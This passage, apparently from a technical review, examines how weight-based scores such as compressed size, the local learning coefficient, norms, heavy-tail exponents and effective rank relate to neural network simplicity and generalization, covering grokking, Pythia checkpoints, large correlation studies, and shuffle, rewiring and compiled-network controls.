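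Even the smallest compressed sizes were too large to give a useful guarantee about error on new data. A one-layer network with these dimensions has about 226,000 weights, or 900 kilobytes, so compressing it thirty- to fortyfold leaves roughly 20 to 30 kilobytes. With about 2,550 training examples, the Occam bound cannot rule out any error rate once the compressed size exceeds 0.9 kilobytes. DeMoss and colleagues' own bounds were vacuous for every network, which they attributed to large models and a small dataset.

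A plain table of the training answers takes just over two kilobytes, so the compressed size of a generalizing network doesn't show that the network is simpler than a table. The evidence is how that size changes during training.

### Why uniform shrinking cancels out

On a fixed grid, halving every weight saves one bit per weight whatever the network has learned. The loss check removes this effect in a scale-invariant network, meaning one whose outputs stay the same when you multiply all its weights by a positive number α. Write the rounding step as

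Q(w, Δ) = Δ × round(w / Δ).

Now shrink the weights and the bin width by the same factor:

Q(αw, αΔ) = αΔ × round(αw / αΔ) = α × Q(w, Δ).

The rounded network is α times the old rounded network, so it has the same outputs and loss, and it passes the loss check exactly when the old one did. If Δ was the widest bin that passed for the original network, αΔ is the widest for the shrunken one. The whole numbers sent to the compressor, round(w / Δ), are also identical, so the compressed size doesn't change.

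Real networks only partly satisfy the condition. Weights that feed into a normalization layer satisfy it, but shrinking the output layer changes the function by making the predictions less confident. The rank cut adds a slight complication because it stores each direction as a vector of length 1, so only the singular values shrink with the matrix. This makes the cancellation approximate, though the singular values are a small part of the file.

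### Why one bin width is still a problem

The argument fails when one layer grows and another shrinks. In the network V relu(Wx), multiplying W by 16 and dividing V by 16 leaves the function unchanged. If both layers could originally use bins of width Δ without changing the network's behaviour, W can now use bins of width 16Δ, but V needs bins of width Δ/16.

A single bin width has to be narrow enough for the layer more sensitive to rounding, so it must fall to about Δ/16. The weights in V then take the same number of bits as before. But the weights in W are 16 times larger and the bins are 16 times narrower, so their rounded values are 256 times larger and take about 8 more bits each. If the layers are the same size, the average increase is 4 bits per weight, or over 100 kilobytes for 226,000 weights. That is several times the compressed size of the grokking networks.

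DeMoss and colleagues note that a separate bin width for each group of weights would compress better, but they used a single width for simplicity. Separate widths would cancel the effect of this kind of rescaling between layers. Rescaling single neurons would still affect the score unless each neuron had its own bin width.

This could affect their main comparison. Weight decay evens out the layers, so some of the extra size of the unregularized networks may be unrelated to memorization. It could also affect the curve within a run. At their settings, plain gradient descent would halve the imbalance about every 350 steps, and their regularized networks generalized at around step 1,000. They used AdamW, so the real rate will differ. Repeating the measurement with one bin width per layer would settle whether the imbalance affects these results.

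### Counting the weights that work equally well

Any particular compressor can miss a shorter description. The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids choosing one by asking how much of the space around a network works about as well as the network itself. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it at a local minimum of the loss on the full data distribution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε approaches zero,

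V(ε) ≈ c × ε^LLC × (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number, usually of less interest. If half of the nearby settings are good enough, one bit is enough to point to the good half. If one in 1,024 is good enough, it takes ten bits. The number of bits therefore grows as LLC × log₂(1/ε), and each halving of the tolerance costs about LLC more bits.

Three losses with two weights each show how this differs from counting weights:

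| Loss near the minimum | Role of the weights | LLC | Extra bits for a tolerance 100 times tighter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w₁² + w₂² | Both always matter | 1 | 6.6 |
| w₁² | The second is unused | 1/2 | 3.3 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | Neither matters if the other is zero | 1/4 | 1.7 |

In an ordinary statistical model, where every weight matters, the LLC is half the number of weights. Neural networks have many redundant directions, so their LLC is lower. If zero is the right output for the network with a zero last layer, and that layer has 512 weights, the LLC is at most 256, even if the earlier layers hold millions of random weights.

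The LLC measures how precisely you must set the weights of a given architecture, which is not the same as the Kolmogorov complexity of the function. Lau and colleagues show this with a model that has a single weight w and mixes a simple function with a random lookup table, in proportions w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. The simple function, at w = 1, has an LLC of 1/2, while the lookup table, at w = 0, has an LLC of only 1/16, because w⁸ stays tiny over a wide range around zero. They call the example contrived and think the two kinds of complexity may be closer in real networks, but nobody has proved it.

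### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can compute V(ε) for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander away from their trained values w* by small noisy training steps, while a spring-like force pulls them back. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at w*),

where nβ sets how strongly the loss restrains the wandering. If the loss hardly rises, many nearby settings work and the LLC is low.

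The method gave accurate estimates for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. These networks have no nonlinear steps, and their true values are known. The true values for ordinary networks are not available, so estimates were compared between training runs. In ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. A stronger penalty on squared weights also lowered the estimate.

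Rescaling a network doesn't change its exact LLC, but this holds only in the limit of small tolerance ε. Lau and colleagues point out that rescaling does change the volume at any fixed tolerance. They also tested the estimator on rescaled ReLU networks, and its estimates stayed constant over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling. They got this result by setting the step sizes by hand using the known rescaling factor, which nobody would have for a real network.

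The spring creates a further dependence on weight size. Suppose the loss is quadratic and has curvature h along some direction. That direction should add exactly 1/2 to the LLC. With perfect sampling, the estimator gives

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ),

where γ is the strength of the spring. In the largest study of language models so far, nβ was 30 and γ was 300. A direction with a curvature of 1 then adds 0.045. Halve the weights of a scale-invariant network and the curvature rises to 4, so the same direction adds 0.143. The estimate has tripled, although the function and the true LLC are the same.

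Shrinking the weights therefore raises the estimate. This makes the ResNet-18 result with the weight penalty more convincing, because the estimate fell even though shrinkage alone would have raised it.

### From volume to bits per weight

The language model study is by Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They first connect the LLC to minimum description length. A sender and a receiver agree on a finite list of networks, such that every network the architecture can express is close to one on the list. Networks that fill more of the weight space get shorter codes. The sender transmits one network and then the data, coded with that network's predictions. The theorem says that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length for n examples by only

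LLC × log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant.

Here the LLC is defined for the true data distribution. The best spacing for the list is a tolerance of about 1/n, because n examples are too few to distinguish networks closer than that. The proof assumes independent examples and an architecture that can represent the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language data.

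They then give a less formal argument for rounding. On a grid of spacing h, each rounding cell for d weights has a volume of about h^d. Setting this equal to V(ε) and ignoring the slower terms gives

bits per weight ≈ (LLC / d) × log₂(1/ε).

But a grid cell can have the same volume as the region of good weights and still not fit inside it. For example, if the loss is w₁², w₂ is unused and the tolerance is 0.0001, the good region is a strip only 0.02 wide. The strip is long enough that its volume would allow a grid spacing of 0.1, but rounding w₁ on that grid could move it by 0.05 and raise the loss to 0.0025, 25 times the tolerance. Ordinary rounding can need far more bits than the formula gives because it uses the same number for every weight, while the formula describes a code that uses none for the unused weight.

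### The test on Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, using the clipping range that raised it least, and compared the number of grid intervals with the estimated LLC. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed finer grids. The relationship was close to linear over a large part of training, with an R² of at least 0.98.

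Results for other kinds of damage were less consistent. Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less reduction in the rank of selected matrices, but the trend levelled off late in training for the largest model. The curves for removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with the LLC. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected trend, but adding noise of a fixed size didn't, probably because the weights changed in magnitude during training.

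The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each line is fitted only to a chosen range of checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues also left out all checkpoints after step 90,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable there. For two of the smaller models, their rounding method failed at step 90,000.

Training time is a bigger concern, because both the estimated LLC and the number of intervals rise during training in most of the models. Urdshals and colleagues report that plotting the intervals against the training step gives similar curves. As with the falling curves in the binarized networks, a shared trend alone could produce a good fit. Comparing several models of the same size, trained with different seeds or data, at the same step would be a much harder test.

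The fit doesn't quite match the formula either. Under the formula, the number of bits should rise linearly with the LLC, so the number of intervals should rise exponentially. The plots show the number of intervals rising linearly, although a line and an exponential are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

The LLC estimates are also far too small, in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. At a tolerance of 0.5, an LLC of 500 would mean 500 bits for an entire model, or less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight for the largest one. Urdshals and colleagues list such unrealistic values among the estimator's problems. They also say that the estimates depend on nβ, and that the only value of nβ with a theoretical justification didn't work reliably at this scale. They keep the settings fixed for each model and assume that the error doesn't distort comparisons between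 its checkpoints. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that as these models train, they need more precise weights and their estimated LLC rises.

### Does training make Pythia simpler or more complex?

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues scored checkpoints from the same family, with 70 million to 1 billion weights, and found the opposite trend. QuBD fell during training and kept falling after the loss levelled off. The top bit-plane stayed nearly flat for most of training and dropped only late, so the earlier decline came from lower bit-planes.

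Both results can be right because the methods measure different things. QuBD estimates how long a description of the rounded weights has to be, without running the network. The loss-based measures assess how much of that description the network's performance depends on.

The difference is greatest before training. Random initial weights get the highest possible QuBD score because they have no pattern that QuBD can detect. But an untrained language model gives nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, as does a model with every weight set to zero, so erasing all the weights would barely change the loss. The function needs almost none of the information in the weights.

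Suppose an untrained network has 1,000 weights of 8 random bits each. Storing them takes 8,000 bits, and the loss depends on none of them. After training, 200 weights matter and the rest have shrunk to zero. Storing the 200 values takes 1,600 bits and storing their positions takes about 720, for a total of about 2,300. The total has fallen because training removed noise, but the number of bits that affect the loss has risen from zero to as much as 2,300 because training added information.

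This is the most likely explanation, but neither paper tests it. The comparison has no shuffled control, so part of QuBD's fall could reflect a change in the distribution of the weights. The rise in the LLC could partly come from changes in weight size acting through the spring, although the finer grids support it independently. A direct test would be to run DeMoss and colleagues' procedure on the Pythia checkpoints and report the size of the weights before and after discarding the detail that the loss doesn't depend on.

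The explanation also accounts for the shape of the grokking curve. The loss-based size first rises, as it does in Pythia, while the network stores individual answers. It falls later because one short rule can replace all those answers. Pythia's checkpoints cover about one pass through a large and varied text collection, so the models keep learning new things, and no single rule can replace everything they have learned.

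### What the loss check leaves open

A tolerance can be a permitted rise in loss or a fixed limit on loss, and the choice can change which of two checkpoints counts as simpler. For example, if an early checkpoint has a loss of 3.0 and a later one 2.6, allowing each to rise by 0.5 sets the limits at 3.5 and 3.1. If both must stay below 3.1, the early checkpoint's loss can rise by only 0.1, so its weights may need to be stored more precisely than the later one's, and the later checkpoint would then count as simpler.

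One way to choose ε is by minimum description length. If the compressed size grows by LLC bits with each halving of ε, and correcting the network's predictions on the n training examples takes another nε / ln 2 bits, the total is smallest at ε = LLC / n. DeMoss and colleagues fitted curves of this logarithmic form to their compressed sizes, and they propose choosing ε by minimizing the same total. But for their small datasets the result may be useless, because a network that has learned nothing takes almost no bits to describe, and a plain list of the training answers is far shorter than the compressed network. Hinton and van Camp had the same problem in 1993.

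The result also depends on which data you use to compute the loss. DeMoss and colleagues used the training examples, so the compressed network may behave differently on other inputs. Because the loss is an average, a network could also get worse on rare inputs while the loss hardly changes. Urdshals and colleagues point out that much of a language model's capacity goes to memorized text, which may be irrelevant to a particular ability. A model might compress much further if it only has to keep its skill at arithmetic than if it has to predict internet text in general, and the two tests could rank a pair of models differently.

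The compressed size is still only an upper bound, and it depends on the compressor. If a better method shrank the memorizing networks more than the generalizing ones, the peak in the grokking curve would be lower or might vanish. Adding the rank cut had the opposite effect, revealing a pattern that did not appear with rounding alone. Repeating the analysis with several unrelated compressors would show how much the curve depends on the choice of compressor.

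## Comparing scores across many trained models

Another way to test a weight score is to compute it for many networks and check whether it predicts how well they handle new data. Researchers usually try to predict either test accuracy or the generalization gap (error on new examples minus error on training examples).

These studies summarize the result with R², the share of the variation that a fitted line explains, or with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of networks whose order is the same on the score and the target, minus the share whose order is opposite, so it runs from −1 to 1.

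A high correlation between a score and the generalization gap is useful if you have to choose a network without test data. It's weaker evidence about why networks generalize, because the training settings can affect both the score and the gap. For example, weight decay can lower both the weight norm and the gap, so the two would correlate even if small weights did not themselves reduce the gap.

### Separating the score from the training settings

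Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large study of this kind. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, stopping each one at the same training loss. The networks differed in depth, width, batch size, learning rate, weight decay, optimizer and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. The researchers then compared 40 measures with the gap between training and test accuracy.

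"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" gives the example of an imaginary score that captures a network's depth perfectly and is random among networks of equal depth. Its tau across all the networks is 0.362, which looks respectable. The paper therefore also computes tau among networks that differ in only one setting and averages the results over the seven settings. The depth score's average is 0.11. A score that responds to only one of the seven settings can reach at most 1/7, or about 0.14.

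Jiang and colleagues also use a conditional independence test to check whether the score still provides information about the gap once the training settings are known. If it doesn't, the settings may explain the whole correlation. A score that passes could still predict the gap only because it tracks some other property.

Measures of sharpness did best overall. For many norms, the correlation had the wrong sign, so networks with larger norms had smaller generalization gaps, particularly when training was noisy. This negative correlation was very strong for the product of the layers' largest singular values, although well-known generalization bounds depend on that product.

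Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging a measure's results across settings, because a measure that correctly predicts the effect of width but gets the effect of depth backwards can have a decent average and still be a bad explanation. They used 24 measures to predict which of two networks has the larger generalization gap, for over 1.6 million pairs, and judged each measure by the change of settings where it did worst. For every measure, there was at least one change where its predictions were wrong 100% of the time.

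This is a strict test, and Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have a limited scope. When they varied one setting at a time, most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but all of them were poor at predicting the effects of width and depth. Norms were better than the other measures at predicting the effect of the learning rate.

They also explain how a norm can predict error without affecting it. A linear classifier assigns labels by which side of a boundary an input falls on, so multiplying its weights by 10 changes no prediction. A support vector machine picks the weights with the smallest norm that separate the two classes by a fixed margin. That norm is small when the classes are far apart, which is also when errors are rare. The norm predicts the error because it reflects the data, and rescaling the weights after training would not change the error.

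### A trend that reverses within groups

A 2020 contest invited researchers to predict how well a set of trained networks would generalize. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) re-analysed about 150 of these networks, some trained on CIFAR-10 and the rest on SVHN. The networks fall into ten groups, and those within a group have the same depth but differ in settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

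Martin and Mahoney compare two kinds of score, both computed from the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of a layer's weight matrix W. One kind, the scale metric, depends on how large the weights are. Their main scale metric is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, averaged over layers.

A shape metric depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. In many trained layers, the density of large eigenvalues λ falls roughly as a power law:

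density ∝ λ^(−α).

Here α is the heavy-tail exponent that Hu and colleagues corrected for matrix shape. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling λ cuts the density to a quarter if α is 2 and to a sixteenth if α is 4. The software starts the tail where a power law fits best, and the final score is the average α over layers. Halving all the weights lowers the scale metric but leaves α unchanged.

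In Martin and Mahoney's theory, training builds correlations into the weights, and these correlations produce heavy tails, so more accurate networks should have a smaller α. Norm-based bounds suggest that more accurate networks should also have a smaller largest eigenvalue. The table gives Kendall's tau between each metric and test accuracy for the SVHN networks.

| SVHN networks | Exponent α | Largest eigenvalue |
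| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 layers | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| 10 layers, one batch size | −0.87 | 0.47 |
| 10 layers, three batch sizes | −0.67 | 0.60 |
| 13 layers | −0.74 | 0.01 |
| All groups pooled | rises with accuracy | falls with accuracy |

Within every group, α falls as accuracy rises, as the theory predicts, but when all the SVHN networks are pooled, α rises with accuracy. The largest eigenvalue's relationship with accuracy also reverses, so it agrees with the norm-based bounds only when the groups are pooled.

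This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Suppose 7-layer networks had exponents of 2 to 3 and accuracies of 80% to 82%, while 13-layer networks had exponents of 4 to 5 and accuracies of 90% to 92%. Among networks of the same depth, those with smaller exponents could be more accurate, but across the pooled networks, larger exponents would go with higher accuracy because depth raises both.

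The CIFAR-10 networks show no reversal. The average tau within groups is −0.41 for α and 0.61 for the largest eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue, a scale metric, therefore ranked these networks more consistently than α did, but in the opposite direction from the one the bounds suggest.

The AlphaHat metric multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue. It removes the reversal on SVHN, where its average tau within groups is −0.53. Martin and Mahoney think this explains why AlphaHat had predicted quality well across hundreds of public models. But on CIFAR-10 its average tau is only 0.11, and its average R² is 0.09. This is probably because α falls and the largest eigenvalue rises as accuracy improves, so AlphaHat hardly changes.

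Grouping by depth also leaves the other settings uncontrolled. In the SVHN group with one batch size, only dropout and weight decay vary, giving six combinations. The exponent, AlphaHat, the ordinary weight norm and the quality of the power-law fit each have a tau of −0.87 there, the value for six networks in perfect order except for one pair. Weight decay could plausibly change both accuracy and all four scores, so this group can't show that the shape of the tail matters.

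### The case for shape metrics

The evidence for α is still better than for most other weight scores. α correlated with accuracy in the predicted direction in all ten groups. The average R² within groups was 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 0.58 on SVHN, compared with 0.22 and 0.28 when predicting test accuracy from training accuracy. Computing α also requires no data.

Martin and Hinrichs (2025) try to derive these metrics from statistical mechanics in *SETOL*. They treat a trained layer as a teacher and consider all student layers whose eigenvalues follow the same kind of distribution. The layer's quality depends on the average overlap between students and teacher, and under their assumptions they can compute this quality from the tail of the eigenvalue distribution. The theory links α = 2 with ideal learning and α below 2 with overfitting. It treats each layer separately, so it leaves out how layers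 interact.

They tested this on a three-layer network that classifies MNIST digits. As they raised the learning rate to 16 times its default of 0.01, α in the first layer fell toward 2, and so did the test error fall. At 32 times the default, α dropped below 2 and the error rose sharply. Reducing the batch size from 32 to 1 gave nearly the same pattern.

The turning point near 2 supports the theory because it is a more specific prediction than a general downward trend. But the learning rate changed both α and the error, which is the common cause that Jiang and colleagues warned about. The training error also fell and rose along with the test error, so α may have tracked how well the network fitted its training data rather than how well it generalized. A stronger test would compare networks with different values of α but the same training settings and training error.

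In the 2025 theory, AlphaHat rises with model quality, but an earlier study found that it fell as quality improved. Martin and Hinrichs suggest the earlier study normalized the matrices differently, but they haven't rigorously checked this.

The logarithm makes such a reversal easy. Two layers with exponents of 2 and 4, each with a largest eigenvalue of 10, have AlphaHat values of 2 and 4. Dividing all their weights by 10 reduces each largest eigenvalue to 0.1 and changes the AlphaHat values to −2 and −4, which reverses the layers' order. If a normalization layer follows each of them, the network still computes the same function.

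### Scores that change when performance doesn't

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many scores are fragile: small changes to training can alter them drastically while performance barely changes. Their main example is the path norm. To compute it, you multiply the squared weights along each route from input to output, add up the products and take the square root. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the result, so the path norm already avoids one major confound.

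One study trained ResNet-50 networks on increasing amounts of Fashion-MNIST data. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the data grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, the path norm was near 0.1 and went both up and down. When Adam's learning rate was cut tenfold, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the data grew. Changing the optimizer or the learning rate barely affected the test error. In another experiment, the same tenfold change in learning rate reversed how the path norm responded to wrong labels in the training data.

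Two networks with the same test error may compute different functions, so a good score might differ between them. Zhang and Louis agree that the choice of optimizer can change the function, but they also compare training runs that compute the same function. They prove that, for scale-invariant networks, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay has an exact counterpart in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay changes over time. Both runs compute the same function at every step, but the weights in the second can become larger by orders of magnitude. Training can therefore produce very different norms for one function, although few people would use such a schedule.

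A stable score can be uninformative too. One measure based on a PAC-Bayes bound changed much less with the optimizer, but it was nearly the same for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. The number of weights in a network is also very stable, but it can't distinguish two networks of the same size.

Zhang and Louis had more success with a measure based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. It ranked the three datasets correctly by difficulty. But it depends only on the architecture and the data, so it can't be used to tell which of two trained networks is simpler.

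### Sharpness and complexity together

Single scores may fail because generalization depends on more than one property. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, using four measures of sharpness and four of complexity. They studied 12 combinations of dataset, architecture and optimizer. For each combination, they trained at least 48 networks, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept those with a training loss of 0.01 or less, which left 24 to 58 networks.

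If one network is both less sharp and less complex than another, it should have the smaller generalization gap. Cheng and colleagues measure how often this prediction fails, which they call the Pareto contradiction rate. This avoids choosing a formula to combine the two measures. However, it ignores every pair where one network is sharper and the other more complex, so a low rate may cover only some of the comparisons.

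The contradiction rate depended heavily on the sharpness measure. For ResNet-18 without batch normalization, the rate was 49.5% for a score combining curvature at the trained weights with the weight norm. It fell to 3.4% when curvature was replaced by the average rise in loss after randomly changing each weight by about half its size.

The table uses this large-change measure of sharpness and compares two measures of complexity. The function norm is the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, so equivalent weight settings have the same norm.

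| Networks compared | Function norm | Weight norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| VGG-13 without batch normalization | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| WideResNet without batch normalization | 31.3% | 40.0% |
| Four CIFAR-10 architectures pooled | 2.1% | 29.9% |
| The same four, with two optimizers | 6.6% | 27.0% |
| Six architectures from two datasets pooled | 2.7% | 30.7% |

The weight norm works well in some individual settings but not when networks from different settings are mixed. This fits the earlier argument that a single training recipe limits which of the equivalent sets of weights a network ends up with. The function norm works much better on the mixed networks.

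Pooling can also hide failures. The last row includes the WideResNets without batch normalization, which had a rate of 31.3% on their own. They make up 47 of the 223 networks, so about 4% of all possible pairs compare two of them. Most pairs compare networks from different settings, where differences in architecture or dataset may make the order easier to predict.

The function norm's success may also come from partly measuring overconfidence. Cheng and colleagues define the gap using loss, not accuracy. If you double all of a classifier's raw outputs, its answers stay the same, but the function norm doubles and so, roughly, does the loss on confident mistakes. You could check this explanation by repeating the analysis with the gap in accuracy. Either way, doubling the outputs doesn't make the function meaningfully more complicated, so the function norm isn't a measure of functional simplicity.

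### Predicting accuracy from weight statistics

Predicting accuracy alone doesn't require a theory of complexity. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports that a few simple statistics of the weights predict test accuracy with an R² above 0.98. It comes with a collection of 120,000 convolutional networks trained on four datasets. The predictors could also rank networks trained on an unseen dataset. *A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling* (2022) extends the approach to a large network initialized with pretrained weights, predicting its final accuracy from its weights after a few epochs.

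These predictors may have learned to infer the training settings from the weights. The learning rate, weight decay and initial weight scale all affect the size and spread of the trained weights, and they also strongly affect accuracy. Predicting accuracy well on a new dataset doesn't rule this out, since a learning rate that is far too low will give poor results on almost any dataset.

A high R² can also come from an easy distinction. Suppose half the networks failed to train and have 10% accuracy, while the other half average 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points. A predictor that separates the two halves but can't rank the working networks still gets an R² of 0.99.

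Three checks would help show what such a predictor has detected:

- Predict accuracy from the training settings alone, then see how much the weight statistics add.
- Compare networks trained with identical settings but different random seeds.
- Rescale neurons without changing the function, and see whether the predicted accuracy changes.

The last check is the most direct. If the prediction changes, the predictor relies partly on how the weights encode the function. Such a predictor could still be useful for networks trained in the usual way, as the weight norm was in some of Cheng and colleagues' individual settings.

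### Accuracy and simplicity

A correlation within a well-defined group of networks can justify using a score to choose among similar networks. But the 100 public image models scored with QuBD differ in architecture and training, so a correlation between their scores and their accuracy would be hard to interpret.

A score could predict accuracy perfectly without measuring how simple a network's function is. A network whose last layer is all zeros computes one of the simplest possible functions, but its accuracy is usually very low. A more accurate network can also compute a more complex function. If the task is to recall thousands of unrelated phone numbers, a network that has stored 90% of them is more accurate than one that has stored 10%, and its function takes more bits to describe.

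## Tests with a known answer, and what a score can say about what a model learned

To test whether a score measures simplicity, researchers can change a network in a controlled way and see whether the score responds as it should, or score a network whose function they already know. Comparing scores with accuracy can't show this, because nobody knows how simple the compared networks are.

| Controlled test | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
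| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescale, reorder or rotate the weights without changing the function | Effects of how the weights encode the function | Whether a stable score is informative |
| Shuffle the weights within each layer | Weight sizes, outliers, clipping and bin width | Differences in scale between rows, and memorization |
| Match networks on norm and loss | Overall shrinkage and a better fit | Some weights shrinking while others grow |
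| Repeat with other grids, layouts and compressors | Dependence on one measuring choice | Confounds that all the versions share |

### Same layer statistics, different function

Researchers have changed trained weights in ways that preserve the network's function, but rarely to check a weight score. Lau and colleagues checked the LLC this way by rescaling ReLU networks. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reordered the hidden neurons of trained networks to see whether Claude, a language model, would still describe the networks the same way. It confirmed on 4,096 random inputs that the reordering moved the outputs by less than 0.00001.

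Even a useless score, such as the number of weights, can pass this test. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (Kumar and Najan, 2026) proposes the opposite test, which changes the function but keeps the statistics of every layer. The test reorders only the columns of the last weight matrix W, so each hidden neuron gets another neuron's outgoing connections. If P is the reordering, W becomes WP. Since (WP)(WP)ᵀ = WWᵀ, the singular values stay the same, and so do the norm, the entropy, the effective rank and the sparsity.

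Swapping the two columns of a network's last layer can reverse the sign of its output. For the input (3, 2), the network relu(x₁) − relu(x₂) gives 1. After the swap, it computes relu(x₂) − relu(x₁) and gives −1.

Kumar and Najan ran this test on 60 public networks trained on CIFAR-10, and accuracy changed by at least half a percentage point in 49 of them. In the same collection, a regression on norms, quantiles and singular values had predicted test accuracy with an average error of 7.5 points, compared with 12.2 for always guessing the mean. Moving the columns doesn't change the regression's inputs, so it would make the same prediction for a rewired network as for the original. It also did worse than guessing the mean on networks whose activation function wasn't in its training data.

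The scores may still be right about simplicity. Specifying which two of 512 neurons to swap takes about 17 bits, so the rewired function is almost exactly as simple as the original. But it may no longer be the function the task requires, so even a perfect measure of simplicity couldn't show that a network has learned the right rule.

### The same weights in random order

To run the shuffled control, you put each layer's weights in random order, score the result and repeat, say 99 times. The shuffled copies have the same norm, outliers, rounding grid and entropy as the trained layer. If the order made no difference to the score, the trained layer would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring lowest of the 100.

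The order of the weights matters to the network's function. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) shuffled weights within layers after 500 and 2,000 training steps, which left performance no better than with the original random weights.

*Ising models of deep neural networks* (2022) applied the shuffling control to increasing fractions of a network's weights. It tested a score borrowed from physics, the width of an energy distribution computed from the weights. For a language model with 125 million weights, the score was 2.74 before shuffling, 2.29 with 1% of the weights shuffled, 1.12 with 10% and 0.92 with 20%. Shuffling the rest made no further difference. The score therefore depends on how training arranged the weights, not just on their values.

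The block-based scores still need this test. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues shuffled synthetic objects, but they compared trained weights with freshly drawn random ones.

A gap between a layer and its shuffled copies can have a trivial cause, though. Suppose a matrix is pure noise, but the weights in half its rows are ten times larger than in the others. A compressor that adapts to each row uses about 0.6 fewer bits per weight on this matrix than on a shuffled copy, because shuffling mixes the two scales. Rescaling neurons can create this pattern without changing the function the network computes. You can check for it by also shuffling only within rows, which keeps each row's scale.

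Memorized answers also depend on the arrangement of the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes, in discussing language models that interpret weights, that shuffling destroys the structure any reader of the weights would use. To look for evidence that a network learned a rule, you would compare the gap for a network trained on real labels with the gap for one trained on random labels.

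In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) shuffle each layer's weights and count the eigenvalues that still lie well above the range expected for a random matrix, which they call Correlation Traps. They trained three kinds of network far beyond grokking, until test accuracy fell again while training accuracy stayed near 100%, a phase they call anti-grokking. The outliers were absent or nearly absent before and during grokking, and appeared as test accuracy declined.

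The name "correlation trap" is misleading because a random shuffle erases the arrangement of the weights. Any outliers that remain must come from the values themselves, most likely from some very large weights. At one late checkpoint, the shuffled layers had 38.2 outliers on average. Subtracting each layer's mean left 36.4, and setting an equal number of the largest weights to zero left 22.8. Prakash and Martin take the remaining outliers as a sign that the traps are more complex than single large weights, but the next-largest weights could account for them. The count may still be a useful warning sign, whatever its cause.

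### Holding the norm fixed and changing the measure

Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tested whether a network's effective rank has settled by the time the network generalizes. Truong again used addition modulo 59 and held the total norm of the weights at a chosen value, so overall shrinkage can't explain a fall in rank. The effective rank of the embedding matrix still fell, from about 50 when the fastest networks generalized to about 7 much later. However, the embedding could still have shrunk relative to other layers, and holding the total norm fixed doesn't match the networks on loss, which can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%.

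Truong also repeated the comparison with other measures, in networks trained with ordinary weight decay. The effective rank was 2.5 to 2.6 times higher when the networks generalized than at the end of training. The participation ratio, another count of directions in use, was 2.2 times higher, and the stable rank was 1.4 to 1.7 times higher. So the decrease is well supported, but its size depends on the measure. All three measures use the same singular values, so a confound that affects those values would affect all three.

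### Networks compiled from a program

A compiler can produce weights for a function that you know exactly. *Tracr* (2023) introduced one that turns short programs in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute, into transformer weights. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) published 121 such programs with their weights.

Researchers have used these compiled networks to test tools that search for circuits. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), for instance, one method identified the circuits in four of them perfectly. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) compiles Turing machines into transformers as part of a theory of description length. But no published study seems to have checked a weight score against compiled networks.

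Network size would confound the simplest experiment, which is to score all 121 networks and see whether longer programs get higher scores. According to *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024), Tracr gives every possible position its own dimension. Compiling a program for 100 positions instead of 10 therefore adds about 90 dimensions for each variable that stores a position, but lengthens the shortest description of the function by only a few bits.

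A better experiment would compare two networks of the same size. Tracr combines two variables by building a lookup table with an entry for every pair of their values. For addition modulo 16, the first network would have one hidden neuron for each of the 256 pairs of inputs and one connection from each neuron to the right answer. The second network's 256 answers would be chosen at random. The addition rule fits in one line, while the random table takes 1,024 bits to describe.

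You can predict how the scores would behave:

- The two networks contain the same weights in different places, so their norm, entropy and sparsity are identical.
- The effective rank of the output matrix is 16 for addition and about 15.9 for the random table, so the random table looks very slightly simpler.
- A block-based score should be lower for addition, because the connections form repeating diagonals.
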